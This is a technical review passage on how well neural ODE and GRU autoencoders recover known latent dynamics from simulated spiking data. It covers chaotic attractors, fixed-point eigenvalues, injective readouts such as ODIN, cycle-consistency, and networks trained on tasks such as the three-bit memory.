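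Each 70-bin segment covered one to two cycles. A chaotic trajectory never repeats, so the evaluation segments were new to the models, unlike the trials in the 2016 Lorenz test. The simulated neurons averaged 1.6 to 1.9 spikes per bin, far more than most real neurons fire in a few milliseconds. This high rate makes the latent state easier to infer.

None of these systems receives an input or performs a task. The starting state determines everything that happens in a segment, so dynamical misattribution can't arise. In the Toolkit paper, Versteeg and colleagues still consider such systems valuable for testing whether a model can reconstruct nonlinear dynamics in general. They add that these systems cannot test whether a model separates inputs from internal dynamics or recovers dynamics that carry out a known computation.

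### Reconstruction and surplus activity

Both autoencoders had the same encoder and linear-exponential readout. They were simpler than LFADS, without its inferred inputs, its Kullback–Leibler penalties or the small set of factors it places between the generator and the rates. A model's latent dimension was therefore the number of state variables in its dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues varied this number and trained five models from different random initializations at each size.

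Larger models of both kinds reconstructed the Arneodo data better, but the GRU needed 10 dimensions to match the neural ODE with 3. This is partly because a GRU has fewer parameters at the same dimension, and would need 17 state variables to have as many in its dynamics as the neural ODE. But the 10-dimensional GRU needed only 330 of these parameters to match the neural ODE's 899, so it doesn't use them inefficiently. Its added state variables, however, can carry activity of their own.

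State R², the fraction of inferred latent variance explained by an affine map of the true state, stayed fairly flat as the GRU grew and peaked at 0.69 with 50 dimensions. The three-dimensional neural ODE scored 0.94. A 10- or 50-dimensional GRU could in principle contain the three-dimensional attractor and leave its other dimensions unused, but its State R² would then have been close to 1.

A different choice of coordinates can't explain the GRU's poor score, because both the true and fitted readouts are linear in the log-rates. However, with 10 neurons and 50 state variables, at least 40 dimensions of the GRU's state have no effect on the current rates. The small number of neurons probably didn't cause the whole problem, because on the datasets with 100 neurons, the neural ODE still needed fewer dimensions and inferred more accurate latent states than the GRU.

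Size affected the neural ODE differently. It inevitably failed with two dimensions, because trajectories in a plane cannot cross, so no continuous system of two variables can be chaotic. Its State R² was highest at three dimensions, fell slightly at five, and then declined gradually as larger models came to rely on inaccurate dynamics. On the Rössler and Lorenz data, the three-dimensional neural ODE again had the highest State R² of all the models. The GRU's State R² on these datasets tended to rise with size and then level off, though on the Lorenz data it began to fall beyond 100 units.

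### Eigenvalues at the fixed points

Versteeg and colleagues also examined the dynamics the models had learned. For each system, they selected a small and a large model of each kind. Starting from 1,024 states on a model's inferred trajectories, they searched for nearby fixed points by repeatedly adjusting each state to reduce the speed at which the model would move it. They then computed the Jacobian at each fixed point and plotted its eigenvalues alongside those of the true system.

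The Arneodo equations show what a correct model should have. Setting all three rates of change to zero gives z₂ = z₃ = 0 and z₁(5.5 − z₁²) = 0, so the fixed points lie at z₁ = 0 and z₁ ≈ ±2.35. In continuous time, the eigenvalues at a fixed point solve

λ³ + λ² + 4.5λ + (3z₁² − 5.5) = 0.

At the middle point, the eigenvalues are about 0.89 and −0.94 ± 2.30i, so the state moves away along one direction and spirals inward in the other two. At the outer points, they are about −1.83 and 0.41 ± 2.42i, so the state approaches along one direction and spirals outward in the other two. Over a time bin of length Δt, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is multiplied by e^(λΔt). These factors are the per-bin eigenvalues that Versteeg and colleagues compared.

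Every model with good reconstruction had three fixed points on the Arneodo and Lorenz data and one on the Rössler data, so the eigenvalues, not the number of fixed points, separated the good models from the bad ones. The three-dimensional neural ODE matched the true eigenvalues very well overall, whereas the three-dimensional GRU could not adequately reconstruct the data or recover the fixed points.

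The large GRUs had 10 dimensions for the Arneodo data and 25 for the other two systems. They reconstructed the activity well, but their fixed points had many attracting directions that the true systems lack. The encoder can misplace the starting state along such a direction with little effect on the reconstruction. If the eigenvalue is 0.8, the error shrinks to about a tenth of its size within 10 bins, and the state then follows the attractor for the other 60. Plots of the large GRUs' latent activity show the result as long tails leading from distant starting states to the attractor. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, half the error would remain at the end of the segment, so training would push the starting state closer to its proper place.

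A neuroscientist modeling a real recording could easily mistake these directions for evidence that the circuit quickly corrects disturbances, when they only reflect how the autoencoder starts its trajectories.

Large neural ODEs also had some of this problem. With 10 dimensions, they captured the main properties of the fixed points in most cases but tended to add decaying oscillations that the true systems do not have. The fixed-point evidence is weaker than the State R² results because it relies on selected models and a visual comparison of eigenvalues.

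### Which parts of the neural ODE matter

The two kinds of model differed in several ways at once. The neural ODE used a numerical solver to run in continuous time, and Versteeg and colleagues trained it in stages, first on a few bins and then on progressively longer stretches, to stop its dynamics from collapsing to the origin. They trained the GRU on whole segments from the start. To find out which differences mattered, they replaced the solver with one update per bin,

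ẑₜ = ẑₜ₋₁ + 0.1 · W₂ tanh(W₁ẑₜ₋₁ + b₁) + b₂,

and removed the other features one at a time. This experiment used the Arneodo data and five initializations of each version.

The term ẑₜ₋₁ at the front is a skip connection. It carries the old state forward unchanged, so the network only has to learn the small change from one bin to the next. Removing the skip connection, which forces the network to produce the entire next state, severely reduced Rate R².

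Replacing the two-layer network with a single layer hurt the model about as much. This result helps explain the GRU's failure, because the single-layer model closely resembles a GRU whose gates always keep 90% of the old state. A GRU can thus learn something like a skip connection, but that alone does not let it describe a complicated three-dimensional flow.

Training on whole segments from the start had only a mild effect, so the different training schedules probably don't explain much of the gap between the two models. Versteeg and colleagues did not find the solver particularly important either, and it made training three to four times slower.

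They reported only Rate R² for these versions, so the ablations show what a small model needs to reproduce the activity. The ablations support the account of surplus activity indirectly, since a model that fits in three dimensions has no spare dimensions for such activity.

In *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs*, Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy (2023) provide independent evidence that capacity matters. They trained networks to reproduce 100 samples of a random 30-dimensional process, a task with no simple rule to learn. Widening the network that computes the flow generally reduced the error, and a more complex flow let a model with fewer state variables capture the same trajectory.

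However, Kim and colleagues also found a memory task on which an ordinary neural ODE did poorly. The network received pulses of any size between −1 and 1 on three channels and had to hold the latest value on each. With six state variables, the ordinary neural ODE, the GRU and the other standard networks all had a mean squared error of at least 0.025. Only a neural ODE with an added gate got below 0.01. The gate multiplies the rate of change, so the network can hold a value by nearly stopping its state. When the pulses were always −1 or 1, every kind of network could solve the task. Chaotic attractors never require a model to hold an arbitrary value, so the neural ODE's success on them may not carry over to brain areas that hold such values.

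### Too many dimensions on the Lorenz data

On all three small systems, the neural ODE had the highest state R² with three dimensions. In a real recording the true states are unknown, so researchers have to choose the size by the likelihood of the spikes instead. This would have worked quite well on the Arneodo and Rössler data, because the curve of likelihood against size bends visibly at three dimensions. On the Lorenz data, however, neural ODEs with 5 and 10 dimensions had substantially better likelihoods than those with 3.

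Versteeg and colleagues suspect that chaos is responsible. The largest Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast neighboring trajectories separate: a small error ε in the starting state grows to roughly ε·e^(λt) after time t. They give exponents of 0.076 for the Rössler system, 0.243 for Arneodo and 1.091 for Lorenz. (The Lorenz value is somewhat high. The documentation of lyapax, a software package that computes these exponents, cites a published value of about 0.906, which leaves the order unchanged.)

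The encoder estimates the starting state from noisy spikes, so some error is inevitable, and a three-dimensional model can't correct it afterwards. An extra variable could hold information about where the trajectory should be later and move the other three toward that position. The model would then fit the spikes better because it had learned dynamics that the Lorenz system lacks.

The explanation is plausible, but the exponents support it less strongly than they seem to. Each exponent measures error growth per unit of its own system's time, and the systems run at very different speeds. A Rössler cycle lasts about 6 time units, so an error grows by a factor of about e^(0.076 · 12), or 2.5, over the two cycles in a segment. One turn around a lobe of the Lorenz attractor takes less than one time unit. Even if a Lorenz segment covers two turns, or about 1.5 units, the factor is only about 5.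 That is about twice the Rössler factor, although the Lorenz exponent is fourteen times as large.

Broader evidence suggests that chaos makes prediction harder. Gilpin tested 16 forecasting methods on his whole collection and found that the best method's error on each system correlated strongly with the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. However, those methods continued a series into the future, whereas an autoencoder receives the spikes from the whole segment before it computes a starting state.

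Chaos also makes a model harder to train if the model reproduces it correctly. The effect of the starting state on a later state is the product of the Jacobians at all the steps in between, and on a chaotic attractor this product grows exponentially with the number of steps. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that the gradients used for training must therefore diverge if a recurrent network's states converge to a chaotic attractor. Training on short segments limits this growth.

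A researcher who chose the size by likelihood would have picked a Lorenz model with too many dimensions. In later work on readouts, Versteeg and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the linear readout.

### Fixed points that the data do not determine

The Rössler system is

dz₁/dt = −z₂ − z₃

dz₂/dt = z₁ + 0.2z₂

dz₃/dt = 0.2 + z₃(z₁ − 5.7).

The Rössler system has two fixed points, one close to the origin in the middle of the attractor and the other near (5.7, −28.5, 28.5), far from any of the sampled trajectories. No model recovered the distant one. All the models also struggled with the Lorenz system's fixed point at the origin, which few trajectories pass near.

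Versteeg and colleagues attribute both failures to the data. If all the trajectories lie within some region, adding to the true f any smooth function that is zero throughout that region changes no trajectory, and therefore no firing rate or likelihood. More spikes from the same region therefore cannot distinguish the two functions. Outside the region, however, the addition can move, remove or create fixed points.

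Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* for systems with several attractors, where the starting state determines which one the trajectory approaches. Infinitely many smooth systems can match the true system exactly on the starting states that lead to one attractor and still be wrong about the others. They also trained three kinds of flexible model on a Duffing oscillator with two attractors, using trajectories that all approached the same one. All three reproduced those trajectories but failed on the other attractor.

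The same architectures learned both attractors when the data included both, so they had enough capacity. When Göring and colleagues took models that had learned both attractors and trained them further on data from only one, the error on the other rose about twentyfold.

Some methods make stronger assumptions and build the equations from a list of candidate terms, such as products of the state variables. Göring and colleagues proved that if the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory is usually enough to determine the dynamics everywhere. All the terms in the Rössler equations are constants, single variables or products of two variables, so such a method could in principle find the distant fixed point from clean measurements of the state on the attractor. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that this approach suits neural recordings. It requires rates of change, which are difficult to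 estimate from spike counts, and nobody knows whether a short list of terms can describe the dynamics of a neural population.

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) still call prediction beyond the conditions seen in training "essentially unresolved". However, they report accurate predictions across some tipping points, where a change in conditions switches a system to a new kind of behavior, without any data from beyond the tipping point.

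Versteeg and colleagues consider fixed-point analysis of brain recordings promising in regions of state space that the data cover densely. They cite experiments in which researchers disturbed neural activity with light and found that fixed points helped predict the circuit's response. Such disturbances can also push activity into states it would not otherwise visit, and so supply some of the missing data.

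## Readouts that hide part of the latent state

The neural ODEs that fitted the Lorenz data best had more dimensions than the Lorenz system, and their linear readout made the extra dimensions easy to use. With a linear readout, activity along some directions of the latent state may not change the predicted rates. An injective readout prevents this by giving different rates for any two different latent states, so ĝ(a) = ĝ(b) only if a = b. A linear readout, log n̂ = Cẑ + c, is injective if no nonzero vector v satisfies Cv = 0. The vectors that satisfy this equation form the null space of C, which always contains nonzero vectors when there are more latent dimensions than neurons.

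### A hidden variable that improves the fit

The one-bit memory shows how a model can gain from a null space. Without input, the memory's single variable moves toward 1 from any positive start and toward −1 from any negative start. Suppose a model has failed to learn this rule and has two variables instead:

ẑ₁(t + 1) = ẑ₁(t) + ẑ₂(t)

ẑ₂(t + 1) = ẑ₂(t)

The predicted rates depend only on ẑ₁. The encoder receives the whole trial as input, including information about where the activity ends up. It can therefore set ẑ₂ to 0.08 if the true state climbs from 0.2 to about 1 over ten bins, or to −0.05 if the true state falls from −0.5 to about −1. The predicted rates then start and end in the right place on both trials, and the correction in ẑ₂ doesn't affect the rates in the first bin.

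Nothing in the memory corresponds to ẑ₂. The true state changes depending on its current value, while the model uses a separate correction for each trial. The model also lacks the stable states at −1 and 1. If the first trial ran for ten more bins, ẑ₁ would reach 1.8.

With an injective readout, this trick causes errors in the model's rates. Halfway through the first trial, the model's state is (0.6, 0.08). A different trial that starts at 0.6 needs a correction of only 0.04, so its state is (0.6, 0.04). If the true state is 0.6 at both moments, the true rates are identical, but an injective readout gives the two model states different rates, so at least one set of rates is wrong. The error may be very small, though, which limits the protection that injectivity offers.

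### A readout that can run backwards

Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, tested whether an injective readout prevents invented features. Their model, ODIN, combines a neural ODE with a nonlinear readout that is approximately injective. The known system was again the three-variable Arneodo system, this time with 12 neurons whose rates follow S-shaped curves:

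nᵢ = 2 / (1 + exp(−ηᵢaᵢ))

Here aᵢ is a random weighted sum of the three latent variables, rescaled to mean zero and variance one. The steepness ηᵢ rises from about 1.6 for the first neuron to 10 for the last, so the last neuron switches almost abruptly between 0 and 2 spikes per bin.

As aᵢ rises, the log-rate levels off at ln 2, and as aᵢ falls, it drops along a nearly straight line. The 12 log-rates therefore trace out a curved three-dimensional surface. A linear readout of three variables can only produce a flat surface, so a linear readout needs more than three variables to follow the bends.

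Versteeg and colleagues trained 75 models, using five random initializations for each combination of three kinds of readout and five latent sizes. All the models used the same neural ODE architecture for their dynamics. The first readout was linear. The second was a multilayer network with two hidden layers of 150 units, which can follow the curves but can also map different latent states to the same rates.

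ODIN's readout, which they call Flow, works in small steps. With three latent variables and 12 neurons, it first appends nine zeros to the latent state. The resulting list of 12 numbers, h₀, is an initial guess at the log-rates. A network M with two hidden layers then adjusts the list 20 times,

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + 0.1 · M(hₖ),

and the exponential of h₂₀ gives the predicted rates.

Padding with zeros maps different states to different lists. An update could merge two different lists h and h′ only if h − h′ = −0.1 · [M(h) − M(h′)], which requires the outputs of M to differ ten times as much as its inputs. The readout is injective if M always magnifies differences by less than a factor of ten. Training did not enforce this limit, so the readout is only approximately injective.

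The reverse pass converts log-rates back into a latent state. It repeats the step

hₖ = hₖ₊₁ − 0.1 · M(hₖ₊₁)

The reverse pass takes 20 steps and then drops the nine extra numbers. It does not exactly undo the forward pass, because it evaluates M at hₖ₊₁ and the forward pass evaluated it at hₖ. If M(h) were −h, for example, each forward step would multiply the list by 0.9 and each reverse step by 1.1, so 20 steps in each direction would shrink the list to 82% of its original values. The reverse pass was much more accurate with the trained models, recovering their latent states with an average R² of 0.997 at three dimensions and 0.988 at ten.

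ODIN also needs the reverse pass to set its starting state, ẑ₀. Its encoder produces 12 numbers, which the reverse pass turns into ẑ₀, while the other models' encoders produce ẑ₀ directly. This complicates the comparison between ODIN and the multilayer model a little, because they differ in how they find the starting state as well as in their readouts.

### Three dimensions and more

State R² averaged 0.70 for the linear readout, against 0.89 for the multilayer readout and 0.93 for ODIN with three dimensions. No larger linear model matched either of the other two at three dimensions. In the 2022 experiments, a three-dimensional neural ODE with a linear readout had scored 0.94 on the same system, but the log-rates in those experiments were linear in the latent state. A wrong assumption about how the neurons' firing rates depend on the latent state can therefore make the inferred latent state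 inaccurate, even if the dynamics network is flexible enough.

At the correct size of three dimensions, the multilayer readout and ODIN performed similarly, so injectivity made little difference. In larger models, the State R² of the multilayer models fell rapidly, while ODIN's remained high. This matters for real recordings because a researcher who wants to avoid underfitting will tend to choose a model that is too large.

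Versteeg and colleagues also varied the size of the readout network and, in a separate search, the penalty on large weights, training 100 models in each search. With ODIN, every setting they tried that gave good reconstruction also recovered the latent state well. With the multilayer readout, good reconstruction did not reliably indicate good recovery, and a stronger weight penalty tended to make recovery worse. Penalizing complexity is therefore a poor substitute for an injective readout, at least on this system.

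Versteeg and colleagues also replaced Flow with a second injective network, an invertible neural network built from coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged and transforms the rest in a way that depends on that part, so the transformation can be undone exactly. The new models had Rate R² and State R² comparable to ODIN's, and their State R² was also stable above three dimensions. Because the two injective designs are otherwise rather different, their similar results are good evidence that injectivity itself matters. Versteeg and colleagues still preferred Flow, because the invertible network's layer width and capacity depend on the number of recorded neurons.

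All this evidence comes from a single known system. Its readout is injective because every S-shaped curve is strictly increasing and the 12 random weighted sums are enough to determine the three latent variables. The experiment therefore does not show how ODIN would perform on neurons that reveal only part of the true state.

### Fixed points and response curves

With three latent dimensions, both the linear model and ODIN found three fixed points in roughly the right places. ODIN also reproduced the eigenvalues at all three, while the linear model approximately reproduced them at the two outer points but missed the rotation at the middle one. The linear readout therefore distorted the inferred dynamics as well as the inferred activity.

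The multilayer model found the fixed points about as accurately as ODIN did, so this result supports flexible readouts over linear ones but does not support injectivity. Testing whether an injective readout also keeps the fixed points correct in models with too many dimensions would require including such models in the comparison.

Versteeg and colleagues then tested whether the models had learned how each neuron responds to the latent state. They used the map used to compute State R² to convert each neuron's true weights to the model's latent space, then compared the model's curve of firing rate against weighted activity with the true one. The linear model could not produce the S-shaped curves. ODIN and the multilayer model both captured the whole range of curves, but ODIN was significantly more accurate across neurons. A correct curve is also useful because it describes how the population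 represents the latent state.

### What injectivity can guarantee in theory

Injectivity alone does not determine the coordinates of the latent state. The earlier argument from φ still applies, because composing an injective readout with an invertible function gives another injective readout. But random noise in the dynamics can narrow the choice of coordinates.

In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024) studied systems of the form zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + εₜ, where f is invertible, the true readout is injective, and ε is Gaussian noise with the same covariance everywhere. Their method trains an encoder and a dynamics model to distinguish the actual next observation from others drawn at random. They proved that, with unlimited data and a perfect optimum, the encoder recovers the true state up to an affine map and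 the dynamics model recovers f in the corresponding coordinates. The noise makes this possible because a curved change of coordinates would stretch it more in some places than in others, so its covariance would no longer be the same everywhere.

This result depends on the dynamics model. In simulations of a system that switched between several linear rules, the method explained 99.5% of the variance in the latent state with a suitable dynamics model, but only 76.8% when the dynamics model copied the current state. The true readout was injective in both cases.

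The proof assumes noiseless observations. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* reaches a similar conclusion for a class of noisy observations that includes Poisson spike counts. Like the first proof, it assumes Gaussian noise in the dynamics and an injective readout. Neither proof applies to the ODIN experiment, because the Arneodo system has no noise in its dynamics. ODIN's high State R² is therefore an empirical result about that model and that system.

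### Effective rank

For a linear readout, the singular values of C measure how strongly it transmits different directions of the latent state to the log-rates. A direction with a singular value of zero is invisible. The ordinary rank counts every value above zero, however tiny, so Versteeg and colleagues used the effective rank, which gives small values less weight. With singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on,

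pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ).

If three of ten singular values are 1 and the others are 0, the effective rank is 3. If the other seven are 0.01 instead, the ordinary rank rises to 10, but the effective rank only to about 3.4.

Versteeg and colleagues measured this effect on a separate dataset in which the Arneodo system drove 12 neurons with linear log-rates, so a linear readout was the right choice. Reconstruction was best with more than three latent dimensions, yet the effective rank of those models never exceeded 4. At ten dimensions it averaged 3.74, so about six dimensions had almost no effect on the predicted log-rates. A linear readout to 12 neurons could have used all ten dimensions, so their lack of effect was a result of training.

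A readout with low effective rank does not prove that the model's latent activity contains dynamics that the true system lacks. The true log-rates vary in only three dimensions, so a ten-dimensional model needs to transmit no more than three. Its latent activity could also stay within the directions visible through the readout. Reconstruction improved beyond three dimensions, which suggests that the models did use the remaining directions, but a direct test must examine the latent activity as well as the readout.

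### Cycle-consistency

Cycle-consistency provides such a test without requiring the true system. It measures how well the model's own predicted rates determine its latent activity. In the Toolkit paper by Versteeg and colleagues, the standard version is linear. It reorders the latent activity and log-rates by variance, fits a matrix C that predicts the log-rates from the latent state, and discards directions that account for less than 1% of the total variance. The pseudo-inverse C⁺ then maps the log-rates back to an estimate z̃ of the latent state. The pseudo-inverse chooses the smallest latent state consistent with the log-rates, so it sets anything in the null space to zero. The score is

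Cycle-consistency = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ(ẑᵢ − z̃ᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ(ẑᵢ − z̄ᵢ)²,

where z̄ᵢ is the average of ẑᵢ, the weight wᵢ is proportional to its variance, and the sums also run over time.

Suppose two neurons have log-rates ẑ₁ and −ẑ₁, and the model has a second variable ẑ₂ that affects neither. The pseudo-inverse takes half the difference between the two log-rates, which recovers ẑ₁ exactly, and returns 0 for ẑ₂. If ẑ₁ has variance 4 and ẑ₂ has variance 1, the cycle-consistency score is 1 − 1/17, or about 0.94, while state R² was 0.8 in the earlier example with the same variances. Cycle-consistency is higher because it weights each variable's squared error by its variance, and squared errors already grow with variance. A small invented variable can therefore be easy to miss.

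The linear version can also penalize a model unfairly, because a nonlinear readout may preserve all the information in the latent state and still have no linear inverse. For such models, Versteeg and colleagues had already introduced a nonlinear version with ODIN. They train a separate network to predict ẑ from the predicted log-rates and report its R².

A readout can pass this test even if it shrinks part of the latent state almost to nothing. Suppose a latent variable with a standard deviation of 1 changes the log-rates by only 0.001. The inverse network can recover it by multiplying the change by 1,000, but the same multiplication turns noise of size 0.01 in the log-rates into an error of 10. Versteeg and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.5, to the log-rates before applying the inverse network, which they had trained without noise. In their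 ten-dimensional models, ODIN had higher cycle-consistency than the multilayer readout when no noise was added, and adding noise reduced ODIN's score less.

The multilayer models' lower cycle-consistency suggests that part of their latent activity was hidden from the rates, which helps to interpret their low State R². Harmless curved functions of the true state could also have lowered State R². But if the model also reproduced the rates well, a network could recover such functions from the rates, so they would not explain the lower cycle-consistency.

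A high score is necessary to rule out hidden invented variables, but it isn't enough. In the Toolkit paper, Versteeg and colleagues warn that an invented variable may change the rates too little to noticeably affect reconstruction. If a neuron fires once per bin on average, an error of δ in its log-rate lowers the log-likelihood by roughly δ²/2 nats per bin. An error of 0.01 in 12 neurons over 70 bins lowers it by only about 0.04 nats in total. If the variable that causes this error also removes errors of 0.1 from half of the bins, the model gains about 2 nats, so training would still favor the variable even though it is technically visible. The version with noise can expose it, but only if it makes up a noticeable part of the latent activity.

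Cycle-consistency also compares a model only with itself. A model with one latent variable and a linear readout gets a perfect score if the variable affects at least one neuron, however badly the model fits. On the three-bit memory task, cycle-consistency closely tracked State R² when the models received the true inputs, but models that had to infer their inputs could score highly even when their inputs and fixed points were wrong.

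A low score can also mislead if the recorded neurons do not reveal the circuit's whole state. A correct model would then contain variables that cannot be read from its current rates. González Laiz and colleagues suggest restoring injectivity with a time-lag embedding, which combines observations from several moments. In the two-variable model of the memory, for instance, ẑ₂ is the difference between successive values of ẑ₁, so it can be computed from two bins of rates but not from one. But recovering ẑ₂ this way doesn't show that it is a real part of the circuit, because the same calculation would recover an invented variable.

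### Recordings from a reaching monkey

Versteeg and colleagues also fitted ODIN to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey as it reached around obstacles to a target. The models received the spikes of 137 neurons from this dataset, which is part of the Neural Latents Benchmark.

| Model | Latent dimensions | Co-smoothing (bits per spike) |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 10 | 0.333 |
| Neural ODE with linear readout | 25 | 0.287 |
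| AutoLFADS | 10 | 0.237 |
| GPFA | 10 | 0.204 |

ODIN predicted the withheld neurons better than a linear-readout model with more than twice as many dimensions. This suggests that the recorded population's activity is related nonlinearly to its latent state, in a way that a linear readout can't describe in as few dimensions. The comparison with AutoLFADS at ten dimensions is less informative because a GRU that small has little capacity. With 100 dimensions, AutoLFADS scored higher than ODIN.

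We cannot tell from these scores which model's dynamics are right. The multilayer readout did about as well as ODIN on the monkey data, although it had produced spurious latent activity in the oversized models of the simulated system. AutoLFADS might have scored higher with 100 dimensions because it captured real features that ODIN missed, or because it had more room for spurious ones. Versteeg and colleagues used the small number of dimensions as their main measure of interpretability, but a model with few dimensions can still have the wrong dynamics.

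Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, show that a model can have a high co-smoothing score without matching the true dynamics. They trained 400 models, with 4 to 15 states each, on data from a system that cycles through four states. All the models had high co-smoothing scores, but some contained extra states and transitions. The readout hid the extra states because they produced the same firing probabilities as the true ones.

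Even with an injective readout, ODIN's fit to the monkey data is also limited because the model has no external inputs and must attribute all changes in activity to the internal dynamics of the recorded population. Versteeg and colleagues note that earlier work had modeled this dataset well without inputs, but motor cortex receives signals from many other areas. If those signals shaped the activity during the reach, ODIN's learned dynamics would include their effects.

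## Networks trained on tasks as the known system

The known systems in the Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit are networks that Versteeg and colleagues trained to perform specific tasks, so each one receives inputs and carries out a computation that its designers chose. This makes them more like a motor area of the brain, which turns signals about a target and the position of the arm into commands for muscles, than the Lorenz, Rössler and Arneodo systems, which receive no inputs and perform no task. The random network in the first LFADS tests did receive pulses, but they only disturbed it.

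### The case against relying on chaotic attractors

In the 2025 version of their paper, Versteeg and colleagues gave two further reasons why chaotic attractors are poor stand-ins for neural circuits. Networks trained on tasks tend to be less chaotic than these attractors, presumably because unpredictable activity makes behavior unstable. The attractors also have few dimensions, while the wide range of animal behavior suggests that neural dynamics have many.

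The 2026 version's main criticism of chaotic attractors is that they have no inputs and perform no task. Versteeg and colleagues now treat chaos and dimensionality as separate questions, since a system that performs a task can be chaotic or regular and have few or many dimensions. They describe trained networks as a complement to chaotic attractors and have added a task with nearly chaotic dynamics.

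The narrower argument is more convincing. A larger chaotic system would address the complaint about dimensionality, but it still wouldn't perform a task. With a trained network, a researcher can check whether the fitted model contains the mechanism that performs the task, such as the stable states that hold a memory.

### From a trained network to simulated spikes

Each dataset begins with a task environment, a program that generates trials and measures how well a network performs them. It supplies the inputs u and the outputs that the network should produce. The network computes

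zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, uₜ)

xₜ = h(zₜ),

where x is its output and h converts the latent state into that output. Training adjusts the network until x is close to the target. The function h is separate from the readout g, which produces the firing rates of the simulated neurons.

Users can train a GRU, a neural ODE or a linear system in this way. Four of the five standard datasets come from GRUs, and the near-chaotic one comes from a simpler recurrent network.

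To simulate a recording, Versteeg and colleagues run the trained network on the task and store the activity of all its units. For most datasets, they then pick N different units at random and turn each one into a neuron. The readout is linear-exponential, so the firing rate of neuron i has the form

nᵢ = exp(aᵢzₖ + bᵢ),

where zₖ is the activity of the unit chosen for that neuron, and aᵢ and bᵢ set the scale and the baseline. In the 2022 tests on chaotic attractors, Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath instead made every neuron a random mixture of all the latent variables. Poisson draws turn the rates into spike counts.

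The neurons fall into two groups, held-in and held-out. A fitted model receives the spikes of the held-in neurons and learns to predict the rates of both groups. It can also receive the true inputs or infer them. All scores come from validation trials not used in training.

The trained networks are "known" in a weaker sense than the Lorenz system is. The Lorenz system has three short equations, and its fixed points can be found with algebra. A GRU with 128 units and three inputs has about 50,000 parameters, all set by training. A researcher can read every one of them and still not know how the network performs its task. To find out, the researcher has to search for fixed points and study the activity, much as with a fitted model. Versteeg and colleagues therefore chose their five tasks based partly on how well researchers already understood them, and partly on the complexity of their dynamics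 and inputs.

### The cube in the three-bit memory

The three-bit memory extends the one-bit memory to three noisy input channels. Each channel carries positive and negative pulses, and each of the three outputs must keep the sign of the latest pulse on its channel. Three signs can combine in 2³ = 8 ways, so the network needs eight memory states.

One way to build this memory would be to run three copies of the one-bit system side by side:

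dzᵢ/dt = zᵢ − zᵢ³ + uᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3.

Without input, each variable can rest at −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3³ = 27 fixed points. Eight have every coordinate at −1 or 1 and form the corners of a cube. All three eigenvalues at a corner are −2, so the corners are stable, and each stores one combination of signs. Another 12 have one coordinate at 0 and lie at the midpoints of the edges. Their eigenvalues are −2, −2 and +1, so a nearby state approaches the edge and then moves along it toward one of the two corners. The six at the centers of the faces are unstable in two directions, and the one at the center of the cube is unstable in all three.

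A pulse whose sign is opposite to that of the stored bit it acts on moves the state along an edge of the cube. As in the one-bit memory, the bit flips only if the pulse moves the state past the midpoint of the edge.

Trained networks typically develop much the same arrangement. Versteeg and colleagues found that the activity of their network forms a cube, with stable fixed points at the corners and unstable ones along the edges. The task does little to constrain the dynamics near the centers of the faces, because the state only needs to pass near them when two bits flip at once. A fitted model should therefore reproduce the corners and edges, but an error elsewhere may only reflect a lack of data, as with the distant fixed point of the Rössler system.

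The search for fixed points minimizes the speed of the dynamics, so it can also return places where the state moves extremely slowly. Versteeg and colleagues call these functional fixed points. The distinction hardly matters for a memory that has to last one trial, because a state that barely drifts in that time stores a bit as well as one that doesn't move. Users also have to specify the input for the search, because inputs can rearrange the cube, just as a pulse removes fixed points from the one-bit memory.

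The network that produces the three-dimensional cube can have more than three dimensions. In *Comparing networks*, a teaching notebook by Versteeg, students train two networks on this task, a GRU with 128 units and a neural ODE with three state variables. Most of the GRU's variance lies in three dimensions, but a significant amount lies outside them. In the notebook, linear regression predicts one network's latent state from the other's with an R² of about 0.93. Students can then try the reverse direction, where the R² can be quite different because three variables cannot linearly predict activity in a fourth independent dimension. So there may be good reason for a data-driven model of the three-bit memory to use more than three latent variables.

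Versteeg and colleagues recommend the three-bit memory as the first test for any new model, because its dynamics are simple and a model's errors on it are easy to interpret. A linear model fails this test, as it fails the one-bit memory, because linear dynamics can't have several separate stable states. LFADS and a GRU-based autoencoder both inferred activity that closely resembled the true cube.

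### Fifteen cognitive tasks in one network

The second dataset, MultiTask, comes from a network that performs 15 cognitive tasks. The network has three outputs and 20 inputs: 15 that indicate the current task, four noisy sensory signals and one fixation signal.

In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, holds it during a delay, and then produces it as a response. Because a direction can take any value around a circle, the network uses a ring of stable fixed points; a small number of separate points would not be enough. The stimulus places the state somewhere on the ring, and the state stays there during the delay. When the response phase begins, the input changes and the ring rotates into dimensions that affect the output.

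A small example shows why the rotation produces a response at the right time. Suppose the output is (z₁, z₂), and during the delay the ring lies in the plane of z₃ and z₄. The output is then zero for every stored direction. If the new input rotates the ring into the plane of z₁ and z₂, the stored direction appears in the output.

A linear system zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Buₜ cannot use an input to control when a stored direction reaches the output. The stored direction contributes Aᵏz to the state k steps later, whatever input arrives in the meantime, and the input can only add to that. The system cannot rely on a fixed delay either, because the phases vary in length. Consistent with this, Versteeg and colleagues found that a fitted linear model made large errors during the memory period and appeared to release the response too early. LFADS and the GRU-based model captured the overall structure of the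 activity in the three output dimensions.

The inputs to MultiTask change abruptly between phases and stay constant within each one, apart from noise, so researchers can find the fixed points separately for each phase. They have also found that such networks reuse the same structures, called dynamical motifs, in several tasks. Versteeg and colleagues think this dataset is at the limit of what researchers can currently interpret.

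### An arm, an oscillation and a nearly chaotic network

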